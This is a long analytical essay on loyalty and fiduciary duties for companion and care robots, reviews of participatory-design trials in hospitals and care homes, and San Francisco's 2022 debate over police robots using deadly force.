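Suppose a robot keeps notes on a resident for her doctor. Under the Canadian reasoning, she could ask the doctor for the notes that informed her treatment. The Australian reasoning would give her no such right, but it might still help her if the doctor owned shares in the robot company. Legislation has since narrowed this difference. According to AustLII's *Access to medical records*, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act now let patients see and copy their records, with exceptions. A statute can therefore give residents access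 to a robot's logs without proof that the robot's operator is a fiduciary.

Both courts agreed that a relationship can be fiduciary for one purpose and not for another. With robots, the same company may owe a resident a duty of loyalty in handling what she confides, but only a duty of ordinary care for the robot's brakes.

### Trustees, lawyers and guardians

Other fiduciaries offer more specific models. A trustee keeps the trust's property separate from other property, incurs only reasonable costs and accounts to the beneficiaries. A lawyer avoids conflicts of interest, protects the client's secrets and keeps the client informed. Benthall and Shekman call such obligations subsidiary duties. They are much easier to turn into software than "be loyal". For example, a rule that the robot must store each resident's recordings separately resembles the trustee's duty not to mix property.

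A guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them alone. Guardianship is the most dangerous model for a robot to copy, even though it seems to fit one that serves people with dementia. Benthall and Shekman describe two legal interpretations of loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows the beneficiary's directions, and under the best-interests model, the fiduciary uses their own judgment to serve the beneficiary. They prefer the best-interests model for AI because users cannot foresee everything a complex system will do.

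When a resident refuses medicine, an obedient robot leaves her alone, while one that follows the best-interests model may keep trying to persuade her. Requiring the robot to be loyal therefore does not settle the conflict between respecting her autonomy and doing her good. The best-interests model is reasonable for choices she never sees, such as how long the company stores recordings of her voice. But when she has understood a choice and made it, the robot should obey her, because she needs protection from a company that thinks it knows her interests better than she does.

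### Companies as information fiduciaries

The law professor Jack Balkin (2015) proposed extending fiduciary duties to online companies that collect personal data, which he calls information fiduciaries. Under his definition, quoted in *Platforms as Trustees* (Haupt, 2020), a business's relationship with a person gives it special duties regarding the information it obtains. He compares these companies to doctors and lawyers, who also learn things they could use against the people they serve.

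The best-known objection to the information fiduciary model is in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and they cannot be loyal to both users and shareholders if the two groups want different things. According to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), Khan and Pozen think the model could solve only a small fraction of the problems with online platforms and would have to undercut the duties to shareholders, basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. They also fear that it would make people complacent about the power of large platforms and distract them from stronger regulation.

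Benthall and Shekman reply that directors must pursue shareholders' interests within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, breaking it would risk fines and damage to the company's reputation, which shareholders would not want. Private hospitals already face a similar constraint, since their owners cannot order doctors to sell patients' secrets.

The reply answers the charge that the two duties are legally incompatible, but it depends on a statute with serious penalties. If betraying residents earns a company ten million a year and the expected fine is one million, its shareholders still gain. Khan and Pozen's other worry also remains. If an insurer pays for only one brand of companion robot, residents would have no alternative, even if the manufacturer were perfectly loyal.

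Such statutes are still rare. Benthall and Shekman point to the European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022, which requires certain data intermediaries to act in people's best interests. These intermediaries help people control who uses their data, so a company that runs a companion robot for its own business would probably not qualify. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and treated Balkin's idea as a model for legislators.

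### Six steps for designing a loyal system

Benthall and Shekman's procedure turns fiduciary law into questions for engineers and auditors. Here it is for a companion robot in a care home:

1. **Context.** What is the setting for, and what roles and rules does it have? In a care home, a nurse may receive health information that a salesperson may not.
2. **Identification.** Who are the principals, the people to whom the operator owes loyalty? The resident is one. The nurse who operates the robot need not be, even though she gives it commands.
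3. **Assessment.** What are the principals' best interests within this setting, and how does anyone know?
4. **Aggregation.** How does the system combine the interests of several principals, such as residents who share a lounge?
5. **Loyalty.** Does the system serve those interests, and does it obey the detailed duties of the setting, such as confidentiality?
6. **Care.** Have the designers met the standard of prudence that the setting requires?

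A team that builds the software before deciding whose interests the robot serves has usually chosen the principal without noticing. If engineers train a robot on what the paying customer likes, the customer becomes the principal by default.

Assessing someone's interests is the hardest part. One method has the software watch what a person does and infer a reward function, a formula that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for her. The standard model is:

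*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* × expected *V*(*s*′)]

*V*(*s*) is the value of being in situation *s*, *r* is the immediate reward of taking action *a*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The discount factor *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

Suppose that an exercise session reduces a resident's comfort by 3 units today and brings her 1 unit of benefit on every later day. If, for simplicity, the benefits continue indefinitely, they are worth *β* / (1 − *β*) today. This is about 2.3 when *β* is 0.7, so she should skip the session, but 9 when *β* is 0.9, so she should go.

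If she skips the exercise, the robot cannot tell whether she cares little about the future or whether the exercise hurts more than 3 units. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a system could learn what a person values and then advise her as if she were more patient. That may be good advice about a pension, but a woman of ninety may discount the future because she expects to have little of it left, and a robot that corrected her "impatience" would be nagging her.

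The obvious alternative is to ask her. Benthall and Shekman leave open whether participatory design could help to assess the principals' interests, and they acknowledge neglecting such methods as a limitation. This gap is large because affected people could most easily influence the result at the assessment step. Month-long trials and card sorting, as in the MIT project, would give the robot's designers evidence that a log of skipped exercises does not contain.

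Aggregating preferences has its own difficulties. A theorem of voting theory shows that if people rank three or more options and one option must win, then either a single voter dictates the result or somebody can gain by voting insincerely. Benthall and Shekman mention approval voting, in which everyone marks each option as acceptable or not, as less prone to manipulation. The law also helps by requiring a fiduciary with several principals to be impartial. The fiduciary may treat them differently, but not out of favouritism or self-interest. The lounge robot may therefore speak louder because a resident has poor hearing, but not because a resident's family pays extra.

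The duty of care covers mistakes that a loyal designer might still make. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that defends an addictive product by saying it took heavy use as a sign of users' interests. A court could call this negligent under a "prudent user rule" based on research about addiction. A company that measured a companion robot's success by hours of conversation would have the same problem.

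Care also extends to a program's starting assumptions. Suppose nine in ten residents in the training data were content, and the robot's observations of a very quiet newcomer would be equally likely whether she was content or miserable. The program will calculate a 90% chance that she is content, even though the observations provide no evidence about how she feels. A careful designer would have the robot report her state as unknown.

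Benthall and Shekman admit that following the steps cannot guarantee compliance, because the law is unsettled and judges may interpret a duty differently after something has gone wrong.

### Loyal AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent legal work has moved from companies that hold data to AI agents that act for people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the common-law rule that an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that this duty requires more than helpfulness. It mentions a shopping service that takes a 20% commission on sales, and suggests that Amazon may have to show that its shopping assistant does not favour Amazon's own goods. Similarly, a robot that quickly finds a resident warm slippers in her size is helpful but still disloyal if it searched only the shop that pays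 its manufacturer.

Lange, a philosopher in Munich, gives the most detailed account of what loyalty would require of developers. He distinguishes three kinds of measurement a company might use to improve an assistant. Signals that track a benefit to the user create no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings reflect the user's interests imperfectly, so relying on them is primarily a question of competence. Engagement measures that the company ties to keeping customers or making money do create a conflict of interest, because the company gains when the user stays longer, whether or not the user benefits.

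He borrows three responses to conflicts of interest from fiduciary law. The company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must keep the conflict from affecting decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour. If neither works, it must stop the activity.

Lange bases these duties on how the product is presented. An assistant that expresses concern and constancy invites people to rely on it, and he treats that invitation as an undertaking by the company to act in their interest. A companion robot invites this reliance more strongly than most software. But a court that followed the Australian judges would be hard to convince, since they did not regard even the relationship between a doctor and a patient as generally fiduciary. Lange's argument is better as a standard for companies and legislators than as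 a prediction of what a court would decide.

One of his proposals also has a drawback, which he acknowledges. To notice that a user is slowly becoming isolated or deluded, a company has to monitor its users, which gives it more power over them. In a care home, a nurse who knows the resident might notice the change without a company analysing everyone's conversations.

### A robot with four parties around it

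A care home may buy a companion robot that a resident talks to every day, while a company runs the software and an insurer pays the monthly fee. Owning the robot does not decide whose interests it should serve, though participants in the Cambridge workshops wanted to know who owned a robot and its data. The Canadian court held that the doctor owned the file but the patient kept her claim to the information in it. Likewise, the home can own the robot and still have a duty to the resident to use what she tells it properly.

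The resident should be the principal, because she confides in the robot and is least able to check what it does. The insurer, the company and the home have legitimate interests, such as controlling costs, but they should pursue these through prices and contracts, not through the robot's conversation with her.

Suppose a woman tells the robot she fell during the night and asks it not to tell anyone. The insurer would like to know, because falls predict hospital bills, but it should learn nothing without her consent. The Canadian Medical Association's policy, which the Supreme Court of Canada quoted, required written consent or a court order before a doctor disclosed records to an insurance adjuster. Avant's *Supreme Court finds doctor’s release of records to insurer was covered* (2025) describes a more recent case that depended on whether a patient had authorised the release.

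The nurse has a much better reason to know, since the resident may be injured. Confidentiality has exceptions for safety, but they should not surprise the resident. She should be told on the first day that the robot reports falls to the nurse, and reminded from time to time if she tends to forget.

The loyalty duty could then consist of constraints like these:

| Constraint | What software can check | What needs a contract or a regulator |
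|---|---|---|
| The insurer gets no data about her without written consent | Whether a valid consent is on file before any message leaves | Whether she agreed freely, and what the company sends from its own servers |
| The nurse gets only the safety reports on an agreed list | Whether each report is on the list | Whether the list is fair |
| She can see or hear what the robot has recorded and sent | Whether the log is complete on the robot | Whether the company keeps other copies |
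| Its recommendations do not depend on who pays | Whether advice changes when only the payment changes | Secret commissions and missing suppliers |
| Nobody rewards it for longer conversations | Little, unless an auditor can inspect the training | Independent review of what the company optimises |
| It sells nothing to her | Whether payment and advertising functions are off | Whether a salesperson uses its data to ring her family |
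| It promises only what the company can keep | Whether it uses phrases such as "I'll always be here" | Notice and a transition period before the service ends |

An auditor could test the robot's recommendations by giving it the same thousand requests twice and changing only which supplier pays a commission. If the advice shifts towards whoever pays, it is disloyal. The robot may still be biased even if it passes this test, because the manufacturer may have left out of the catalogue every supplier that refused to pay. The auditor can detect that only by comparing the catalogue with the suppliers on the market and with the company's accounts.

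The insurer's fee could create a conflict of interest that testing what the robot says would not reliably reveal. If the company earns a bonus for each hospital admission it avoids, it gains when the robot tells a woman with chest pain to lie down for a while. The home should insist on a flat fee, which removes this conflict. If the insurer refuses, the robot should call the nurse and give no advice about whether to seek medical help.

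Contracts work best when the party that can enforce them wants to. The home would sue a company that broke its robots, but it may not object to a robot that recommends the home's own hairdresser. A regulator, or an independent body with access to the logs, therefore has to handle conflicts of interest that benefit the home. The home's manager also should not waive the constraints on behalf of a resident with dementia. Her guardian could if he gains nothing from it, but he should still respect any sign that she does not want the robot in her room.

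### Can the robot owe the duty itself?

A fiduciary who breaches their duty has to hand over any profits from the breach and compensate for any losses. A robot has no profits or money, and a court cannot meaningfully punish it. Benthall and Shekman therefore use "Fiduciary AI" for a system that upholds the duties of the people or company operating it. The term "loyal robot" is harmless as shorthand for a design goal, but a company should not be able to answer a complaint by blaming the robot.

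Several parties may share the operator's role, and Lange holds that those who share control also share the duties. In the care home, the company would be responsible for how it trained the robot, and the home for the instructions it added and the list of reports it chose. If the insurer made its payments conditional on certain data, it would have taken some control too. In custody, the arrangement would favour the user less, because the operator also owes duties to other prisoners, staff and the public.

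None of these legal and technical works describes a deployed robot under an explicit fiduciary duty, though one may exist under an unpublished private contract. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) states that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. A robot can still come under such a duty indirectly when a lawyer, a trustee or, in Canada, a doctor uses it to serve a client or patient, because professionals keep their own duty when they delegate a task to a machine.

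A home that wants more than this can write the constraints into its purchase contract. In many legal systems, however, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the resident is not one of them. The contract should therefore state that she, or someone acting for her, can enforce the constraints directly, including against the home.

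## Trials in hospitals and care homes

A contract can limit what a robot does to a resident, but someone decides what the robot is for before the contract is signed, and users seldom take part in that decision. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, reviewed 39 studies in which people used social robots for health or care where they lived. In only one had the target users fully taken part in designing the robot. In seven others, researchers had asked people about their preferences and their attitudes to an existing concept before developing it. Another 27 used robots designed without their target users, some of them ready-made products and others from makers who had started with a technology rather than a need. The remaining four were unclear about user involvement.

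The review covers private homes and supported-living flats, so its setting is closer to that of the publicly funded companion robots in a later section than to a hospital ward. Its geographic coverage is also narrow. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues say in their abstract that all the studies took place in high-income countries, but in their results section they identify two in China as exceptions.

The only fully co-designed robot was Hobbit, a home robot for older people. Its target users worked with pictures and built prototypes in two workshops before it went into anyone's home. Hobbit still appears repeatedly in the review's lists of barriers, for poor performance, problems with its size, a mismatch with people's expectations and users' lack of control over it. We can't tell from one robot whether co-design helps, but Hobbit's problems are a reason not to expect too much from two workshops.

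Co-design could succeed in at least four ways:

1. **People felt heard.** Participants believed that others took their views seriously.
2. **The design changed.** The robot does something different because of what they said.
3. **Behaviour in use improved.** The robot did its job better, or people made better use of it.
4. **Health or welfare improved.** Patients fell less often, for example, or felt less lonely.

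Nurses may persuade an engineer to add a feature that nobody uses, and even a widely used robot may not improve patients' health.

### Six imaginary robots for people with frailty

The Emergence network, launched in 2022, links British universities with care and housing providers, regulators and robotics firms. It focuses on frailty, a loss of physical reserves that makes an older person more likely to fall, become disabled or end up in hospital. *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* explains why the network wanted more than a clinical description of frailty. A test may show that someone's grip has weakened, and a clinician may prescribe exercises, but the person's own problem may be that she can no longer open jars of her favourite food and has started to eat less. A robot could open the jars, but easier packaging or a meal delivery might work just as well.

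The researchers held two rounds of workshops at three places in the UK. Twenty people aged 55 to 96 took part, along with a smaller number of relatives, friends and carers. In the first round, small groups talked through a fictional older person's day, such as "Dorothy's", from getting up to going to bed. This let participants discuss incontinence or loneliness without mentioning their own, though many were quite willing to talk about their own anxieties.

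The team then invented six robots to address the difficulties people had described. They included an exercise coach, a cooking assistant, a robot pet and a toileting robot called Toilittle. In the second round, participants looked at drawings of the robots and said whether they would want each one, and why. The researchers avoided real machines because a real robot reflects decisions its designers have already made, including the decision that a robot is the right solution. However, drawings could not show participants what a month with Toilittle would be like, whereas participants in the MIT project had lived with their robot.

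Several of the participants' questions could be added directly to a list of requirements. One participant asked, "Can you tell it to stop?" Others asked who decides how much exercise a robot should urge its owner to do, where they would store it and who would repair it. Some worried that they could not afford the electricity.

The network has passed the results on to developers through packs of illustrated cards, funding calls and a summer school. Its researchers say it is too soon to know whether this has affected the robots developers build. Participants could correct the facilitators' notes during the workshops, but the team did not bring them back to check the final analysis. Participants also gave feedback on the workshops, but the published findings do not cover whether they felt heard.

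No one with severe frailty or dementia attended, nor did anyone from a care home, and all the older participants described themselves as White British. The network has asked health professionals about people with severe frailty in separate workshops. That is better than leaving them out, but the frailest people again depend on somebody else to say what they want.

### Three full-size prototypes

Bai, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, had participants build their robot ideas at full size so that they would run into problems a drawing can't show, such as a robot getting stuck in a doorway. Twenty-two people met on a university campus for three hours a week over 14 weeks. They included eight health workers, two residents of a long-term rehabilitation facility, and programmers, artists and makers. They split into three teams to design robots for an emergency department,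 a sleep clinic and the rehabilitation facility. The robots were to take over chores, such as fetching supplies, that keep staff away from patients.

The teams began with storyboards that contained 19 possible roles for a robot. They turned some of these into seven cardboard models and finally built three full-size prototypes, designed to sit on a wheeled TIAGo base. Each stage exposed problems that the previous one had hidden:

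- The emergency team's first model was a head on a base. Somebody thought it looked like furniture, so the team rounded it into a bear.
- The sleep clinic's team swapped two drawers after building them at full size, so that technicians would not have to stoop.
- The rehabilitation team found that its drawer was too small and enlarged it.

The educational sessions revealed other hazards. The head of the sleep clinic asked what would happen if the robot, which the researchers had demonstrated in a dry laboratory, rolled into one of the wet shower areas that disabled patients use.

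There is therefore good evidence that the designs changed and some evidence that people felt heard. Eight of the 11 participants interviewed valued the exchange of expertise, and one artist and former carer said it had made her feel that her ideas were useful as well as creative. Bai and colleagues point out that participants who had known the researchers for a long time may have held back criticism. The work was also unpaid, which probably attracted people who already liked robots. The paper reports no use of the prototypes with patients, so it provides no evidence on the other two outcomes.

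Some team members had more influence than others. The emergency team considered a robot to check patients in, but chose one that delivers supplies because a doctor said it would be most useful. He may well have been right, but nobody had joined the team as an emergency patient, and people who have spent hours in a waiting room might have ranked the two ideas differently.

Full-size models also reveal some kinds of problem better than others. One rehabilitation storyboard showed the art therapist receiving a "receipt of interactions" from the robot at the end of the day, which might help to monitor residents' mental state. A resident who plays a game with the robot may not expect her therapist to read the result. Changing a physical feature, such as the size of a drawer, will not reveal this problem, so a team also needs someone to ask where the data goes.

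### What nine of them thought afterwards

Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026), for *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, interviewed nine participants from the 14-week project about how their views of healthcare robots had changed. The follow-up therefore does not add an independent group.

The interviewees rated how promising they found healthcare robots before and after the project, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five gave a higher rating for after the project, three gave the same rating, and one gave a lower one. The lower rating may be the study's best evidence that a participant learned something, because it came from a health worker and artist who had arrived "imagining robots doing everything" and left with a more realistic idea of what they cost and can do.

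Participants gave both ratings at the end, from memory. After spending 42 hours on a robot, they may have remembered being more doubtful at the start than they were. The ratings also measure none of the four outcomes, because they concern healthcare robots in general, and a participant can become more hopeful about those without feeling that anybody listened to her.

Four interviewees wanted staff to respect patients' preferences, for instance by asking patients beforehand whether they are comfortable with robots and offering an alternative. Seven expected a robot to make the hospital seem more advanced or safer, which would give hospitals a reason to buy one even if it did no useful work.

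### A patrolling robot on a hospital ward

*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (Gebellí and Ros, 2025) describes a robot that the researchers spent eight months co-designing with the staff of a ward in Badalona, Spain, and then tested there for two more months. Most of the ward's patients are elderly and highly vulnerable, and stay for weeks or months with orthopaedic conditions. Both researchers work for PAL Robotics, which makes the TIAGo robot they used.

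The researchers first met the hospital's head of innovation to agree on the project's scope, and then visited the centre to see an ordinary day. The head of nurses and the main geriatrician joined them at a larger meeting, where the group suggested jobs for the robot, including patrolling the rooms for falls, checking a room on request, carrying medicines and blankets, and making video calls. Three weeks later the researchers had a remote-controlled TIAGo robot. For a week they followed the staff with it for four hours a day, at various times between nine in the morning and midnight. A nurse could ask the robot for something, and a researcher would operate it to carry out the request. This let staff react to a robot during their work instead of having to imagine one in a meeting room. The week produced two more ideas, deliveries to patients and calls between patients and staff.

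The project then changed course, and the robot had to run without an operator, fit into the ward's routine and be ready in five months. The researchers and main stakeholders agreed that it could do only one job under these conditions, so they kept the patrols and dropped everything else. The staff had a real say, but only over what the engineers could build in time. They had not rejected the other jobs. During the final test, one staff member mentioned video calls in three consecutive weeks, and another still wanted the robot to deliver medicine or juice.

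The patrolling robot would look into rooms that the staff had selected and send an alarm to their phones if it saw somebody on the floor. For especially vulnerable patients, it could also report that they were out of bed or that their door was closed. The staff shaped many of the details. They worried most about falls at night, so the robot got a thermal camera. They accepted some false alarms as long as they could dismiss them easily, so the researchers designed the robot to report anything that might be a fall. The staff also needed to be able to pause it. During the test, the researchers dimmed its screen at night after a complaint and made it play a sound before entering a room because several people expected a greeting.

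To decide which possible misunderstandings to test first, the researchers gave each one two scores from 0 to 5:

priority = (probability of the situation + severity of the misunderstanding) / 2

This scoring is easy to use with nurses, but it gives a 3 both to a rare and dangerous misunderstanding (1 and 5) and to a common and trivial one (5 and 1). Gebellí and Ros mention that some projects might use the higher of the two scores instead. That would be safer on a ward, because both misunderstandings would get a 5 and the dangerous one could not end up in the middle of the list.

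### Three falls, none detected

Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part in the test. The robot ran for five weeks, stopped for three because of a hardware fault and a holiday, and ran for two more. It patrolled for 328 hours in total and made 7,656 room checks. It sent the following alarms:

| Alarm | Total | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the floor | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Vulnerable patient out of bed | 5 | 2 | 3 |
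| Door closed | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| Robot stuck and in need of help | 225 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The figures for doors are unreliable because some staff at first recorded correct alarms as false and false alarms as correct. Three patients fell during the test, and the robot missed all three falls because it was idle or in another room. It got stuck about once in every three patrols, and staff had to clear its path or take it back to its charger.

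Gebellí and Ros consider the robot robust enough for long-term use and its performance sufficient for the task. The claim about robustness is fair for a prototype that drove 78 kilometres around a crowded ward, but the claim about performance is hard to accept for a robot whose main purpose was to detect falls. They base their judgement of performance partly on staff ratings of the system's usability. These ratings dropped significantly in the first two weeks, and by the end were no longer significantly below their starting level. But only seven people answered the last questionnaire, so it could easily have missed a real decline.

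The staff disagreed about the robot. One used it more and more, and said, "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can." Another tested it by lying down on the floor. The robot did not detect this, and colleagues lost confidence in it. A third hardly used it because others on the same shift handled it.

Staff also became overconfident about how the robot worked. The researchers compared staff's ratings of their own understanding with their answers to six multiple-choice questions. Both improved over the ten weeks, but by the end staff rated their understanding significantly higher than their answers justified. This is a safety problem on a ward because a nurse who wrongly believes the robot can detect a fall in the corridor has less reason to look there herself.

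### Feeling safer

Many people liked the robot anyway. Nurses said that it gave them peace of mind and that patients felt accompanied and watched over. Patients missed it on days when it had not come round. Gebellí and Ros suggest that this was a placebo effect, since people felt a benefit that the robot's performance could hardly explain.

The comparison with a sugar pill is only partly right. If a lonely patient enjoys a robot's daily visits, the company is a real benefit, even if the robot would not detect a fall. But believing that it would could leave her worse off than having no robot, because she may get up without calling anyone and a nurse may check on her less often. The researchers did not measure whether this happened, and without a comparable ward that had no robot, they could not tell how large the placebo effect was. Staff should at least have told patients that the robot might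 miss a fall, since knowing this would not have spoiled their enjoyment of its visits.

Gebellí and Ros also warn that the research itself probably changed how staff behaved, since people often act differently when they know they are being observed (the Hawthorne effect). The staff expected regular questions about the robot, some of which felt like an exam. One staff member planned to spend a weekend shift trying things out. The hospital management's support for the project added pressure. "I am using it because we have to," another staff member said. The patrol hours therefore show how much staff used the robot while researchers kept asking about it, and may be a poor guide to its use in the following year.

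### The patients were not asked

The ward's patients had no formal part in the design. Gebellí and Ros describe them as curious and generally open to the robot, but most of what is known about their reactions comes from the staff. One nurse or assistant mentioned one patient who did not want the robot in the room. Staff chose which rooms it visited, so this patient needed their help to keep it out.

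Staff decided that the robot should raise an alarm about closed doors because they wanted to be able to see vulnerable patients at all times. This is a reasonable way to prevent falls, but a patient who is undressed, on the phone or in tears may have good reason to shut the door. Patients could have proposed an exception, such as 15 minutes of privacy before the alarm.

The researchers built in some protection. The robot sent images only when it raised an alarm, only to authorised phones, and stored none of them. Participating staff gave written consent. However, the hospital's parent organisation waived the requirement for ethical approval because it regarded the project as innovation and not research. The robot took two cameras into patients' rooms at night, which affects patients in the same way whether the project is called innovation or research.

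### Nursing guidelines in a Pepper robot

CARESSES, a project funded by the European Union and Japan, took its norms from nursing. Nurses have long studied how culture affects what patients want from care, and according to *Caring robots are here to help* (2018), nurse researchers were assigned to write guidelines for robots in "transcultural nursing". Engineers then developed software so that Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, could follow them. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) describes the project as probably the first attempt to build a culturally competent robot.

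Such a robot starts with general knowledge about a culture but treats it as provisional, because people within a culture differ. For example, it might greet an older Japanese woman with a bow, then switch to a wave if she says she prefers one. This gives residents some influence over how their own robots behave, if the robots understand their corrections, but no say in what the robots are for or whom they report to. The guidelines matter most early on, when the robot knows little about a resident and is most likely to treat her according to a stereotype.

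Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, tested the robot in care homes in England and Japan. They assigned residents at random to three groups:

- **Full version**: Pepper with the complete culturally competent software.
- **Limited version**: Pepper with a reduced form of the software.
- **Usual care**: no robot.

Residents in the first two groups had Pepper for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Thirty-three people completed the trial, or about 11 per group. Emotional wellbeing, measured with a standard health questionnaire, improved significantly compared with usual care, both in the group with the full version and in the two robot groups combined. Physical health did not change significantly. Science Focus, in *'Culturally competent' robot improves mental health in the elderly*, reported a small positive effect on loneliness, but the difference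 from usual care was not statistically significant.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the trial "cautiously supports" the value of such robots for psychological wellbeing, and they are right to be cautious. The trial was single-blind, so residents may not have known which version of Pepper they had, but they knew whether they had a robot. Some of the benefit may have come from novelty or from the attention the experiment brought. Two weeks is too short to tell, and Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that people often lose interest once they know what a robot can do.

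Comparing the two versions of Pepper is more informative, because both groups got a robot and a similar amount of attention. If the full version had clearly done better, the nurses' guidelines would have been a likely reason. But the significant improvements the team highlights are both over usual care. They suggest that two weeks with Pepper can lift residents' mood, but it is unclear how much the cultural knowledge contributed.

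The project's partners also had something to gain. They included SoftBank Robotics, which sells Pepper, and Advinia, a care home company that provided test sites in England and appears among the researchers' affiliations. Random assignment protects well against wishful thinking, but an independent team should repeat the trial with more people. Chris Papadopoulos told Science Focus that it was the largest study so far of autonomous social robots for older people in care settings. If so, studies in this field have been small, since this one ended with 33 residents.

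### Which outcomes the projects measured

| Project | People felt heard | The design changed | Behaviour in use improved | Health or welfare improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | No results published | Participants' difficulties led to six drawings, but no robot | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bai and colleagues | Partly, in interviews | Yes, at each stage | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gebellí and Ros | Not measured | Yes, before and during the test | Use and errors recorded, without a comparison | Not measured |
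| CARESSES | Not a main outcome of the trial | Nurses' guidelines shaped the software | Attitudes to robots improved, according to Science Focus | Emotional wellbeing improved compared with usual care |

The projects in which staff and patients most influenced the design have no results on health. CARESSES measured health, but nurses and engineers shaped its robot more than residents did. Even taken together, these projects provide no evidence that participation in design makes patients healthier.

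None of these projects compared a co-designed robot with one designed without its users. The review of 39 studies can't support that comparison either, because it includes only one fully co-designed robot, which differed from the rest in many other ways. CARESSES comes closest in method because it gave two groups the same robot with different software, but the versions differed in cultural knowledge, not in whether users took part in the design.

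Partway through the test in Badalona, patients and staff from a palliative care unit moved onto the ward, and use of the robot fell. The new staff had not helped to design the robot and were more sceptical of it, so people may accept a robot more readily if they helped to design it. But the new patients were also sicker and had more visitors, which left less need for patrols and less room for the robot to drive.

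Differences in technical quality can easily hide any benefit of participatory design. Gebellí and Ros trace most of the robot's perception errors to poor or missing depth measurements, and recommend a better camera. That would probably improve its alarms more than another month of workshops. A fair comparison between robots designed with and without participation would give both the same sensors and vary only the choice of tasks and rules.

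## Robots in policing, courts and prisons

A man who has barricaded himself in his flat cannot make the police keep their robot out, and a prisoner cannot move to a prison that has none, whereas a hospital patient who dislikes a robot can at least ask a nurse to keep it out of her room. The operators also have coercive power. Police can use force, courts can pass sentence, and prison staff control when a person eats, sleeps and sees a doctor. One side in a prosecution may win because of a robot's mistake, while staff and patients on a ward normally both want such mistakes corrected.

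Individual refusal therefore offers little protection. The remaining safeguards are the duties of the professions involved and the decisions public bodies make before anyone encounters the robot.

### Five duties that could constrain a robot

The guardrails in this table are illustrations, not features of existing machines.

| Duty | What it requires | A possible guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Due process | A person can learn the case against him and contest it | The defence receives the robot's recordings, logs and known error rates |
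| Impartiality | Officials treat like cases alike and favour neither side | The police publish where they send the robot and why |
| Confidentiality between lawyer and client | Nobody else hears their legal discussions | The robot cannot enter rooms where they meet |
| Proportionate force | Force is no greater than the threat justifies | The robot carries no weapon, and a named officer answers for any physical contact |
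| Care in custody | Staff protect the health and safety of the people they detain | A robot that registers distress calls health staff, who must respond |

Engineers can enforce some guardrails much more fully than others. A map in the robot's software can keep it out of rooms where lawyers meet clients. Switching off its microphones would be a weaker safeguard, because a client who sees the robot may still hold something back.

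Impartiality is harder to build into a robot. Azeem and colleagues point out that a robot can treat everyone alike and still be unfair if only certain groups encounter it. A laboratory test of its behaviour would not detect this, so somebody has to examine records of where the police use it.

Police officers must judge in the moment whether force is proportionate, and using a robot changes which dangers they have to weigh. An officer facing a gunman may have to shoot to save her own life. If she is operating a robot from a safe distance, only the danger to other people can justify killing him.

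### How San Francisco allowed lethal robots for a week

In 2022 the San Francisco police had a dozen working ground robots, which they used to assess bombs or see where visibility was poor. According to the public broadcaster KQED, none had delivered an explosive. Dallas police had used a robot to deliver one in 2016 to kill Micah Johnson, the main suspect in the shooting of five officers at a protest. *CAT(0) geometry, robots, and society* (2019) says this was seemingly the first time that US police had killed someone with a robot.

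The question reached San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors because of a new state law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481). It requires police forces to list their military-type equipment, define its permitted uses and get the policy approved. Events then moved quickly:

1. The police submitted a draft that did not mention whether robots could use force.
2. Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a ban. OPB's *San Francisco considers allowing law enforcement robots to use lethal force* (2022) quotes it: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person."
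3. The police crossed out his sentence in red. Mission Local (2022) reports that their replacement allowed deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other force option. A committee unanimously accepted a version of this.
4. On 29 November the full board approved the policy by 8 votes to 3. It added that officers must first try other force or de-escalation and conclude that these would not work, and that only a few senior officers could authorise the robot's use.
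5. Protests followed, including a rally outside City Hall on 5 December that drew about a hundred people, according to Valrey, in *SFPD's killer robots are off the table for now*.
6. On 6 December the board banned the use of robots for deadly force. Fortune (2022) reports that it also sent the question back to a committee, so supervisors could still allow limited use later. Fortune calls the vote unanimous, though press counts differed.

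In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Chief William Scott described the robots as a last resort at a time of mass violence. This is a serious argument, because a ban may lead to an officer's death if a gunman is still shooting people and nobody can reach him safely. *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (Symon, 2022) reports that critics of the reversal made that point.

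However, the policy was a poor guardrail for such a narrow case. The digital-rights group EFF noted that it let police bring the robots when making arrests and executing warrants, which covers much of ordinary police work. The police version also compared a risk with a "force option", which gives a commander no clear test. The later amendments were better but still left senior officers to decide whether the alternatives had failed.

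### What gave residents leverage

AB 481 required the police to put their intentions in writing and ask elected officials for permission. This allowed Peskin to notice that the draft didn't address the most important question, whether police could use robots to kill people. Without such a law, the police could have decided this internally, and residents might have learned of the decision only after someone had died.

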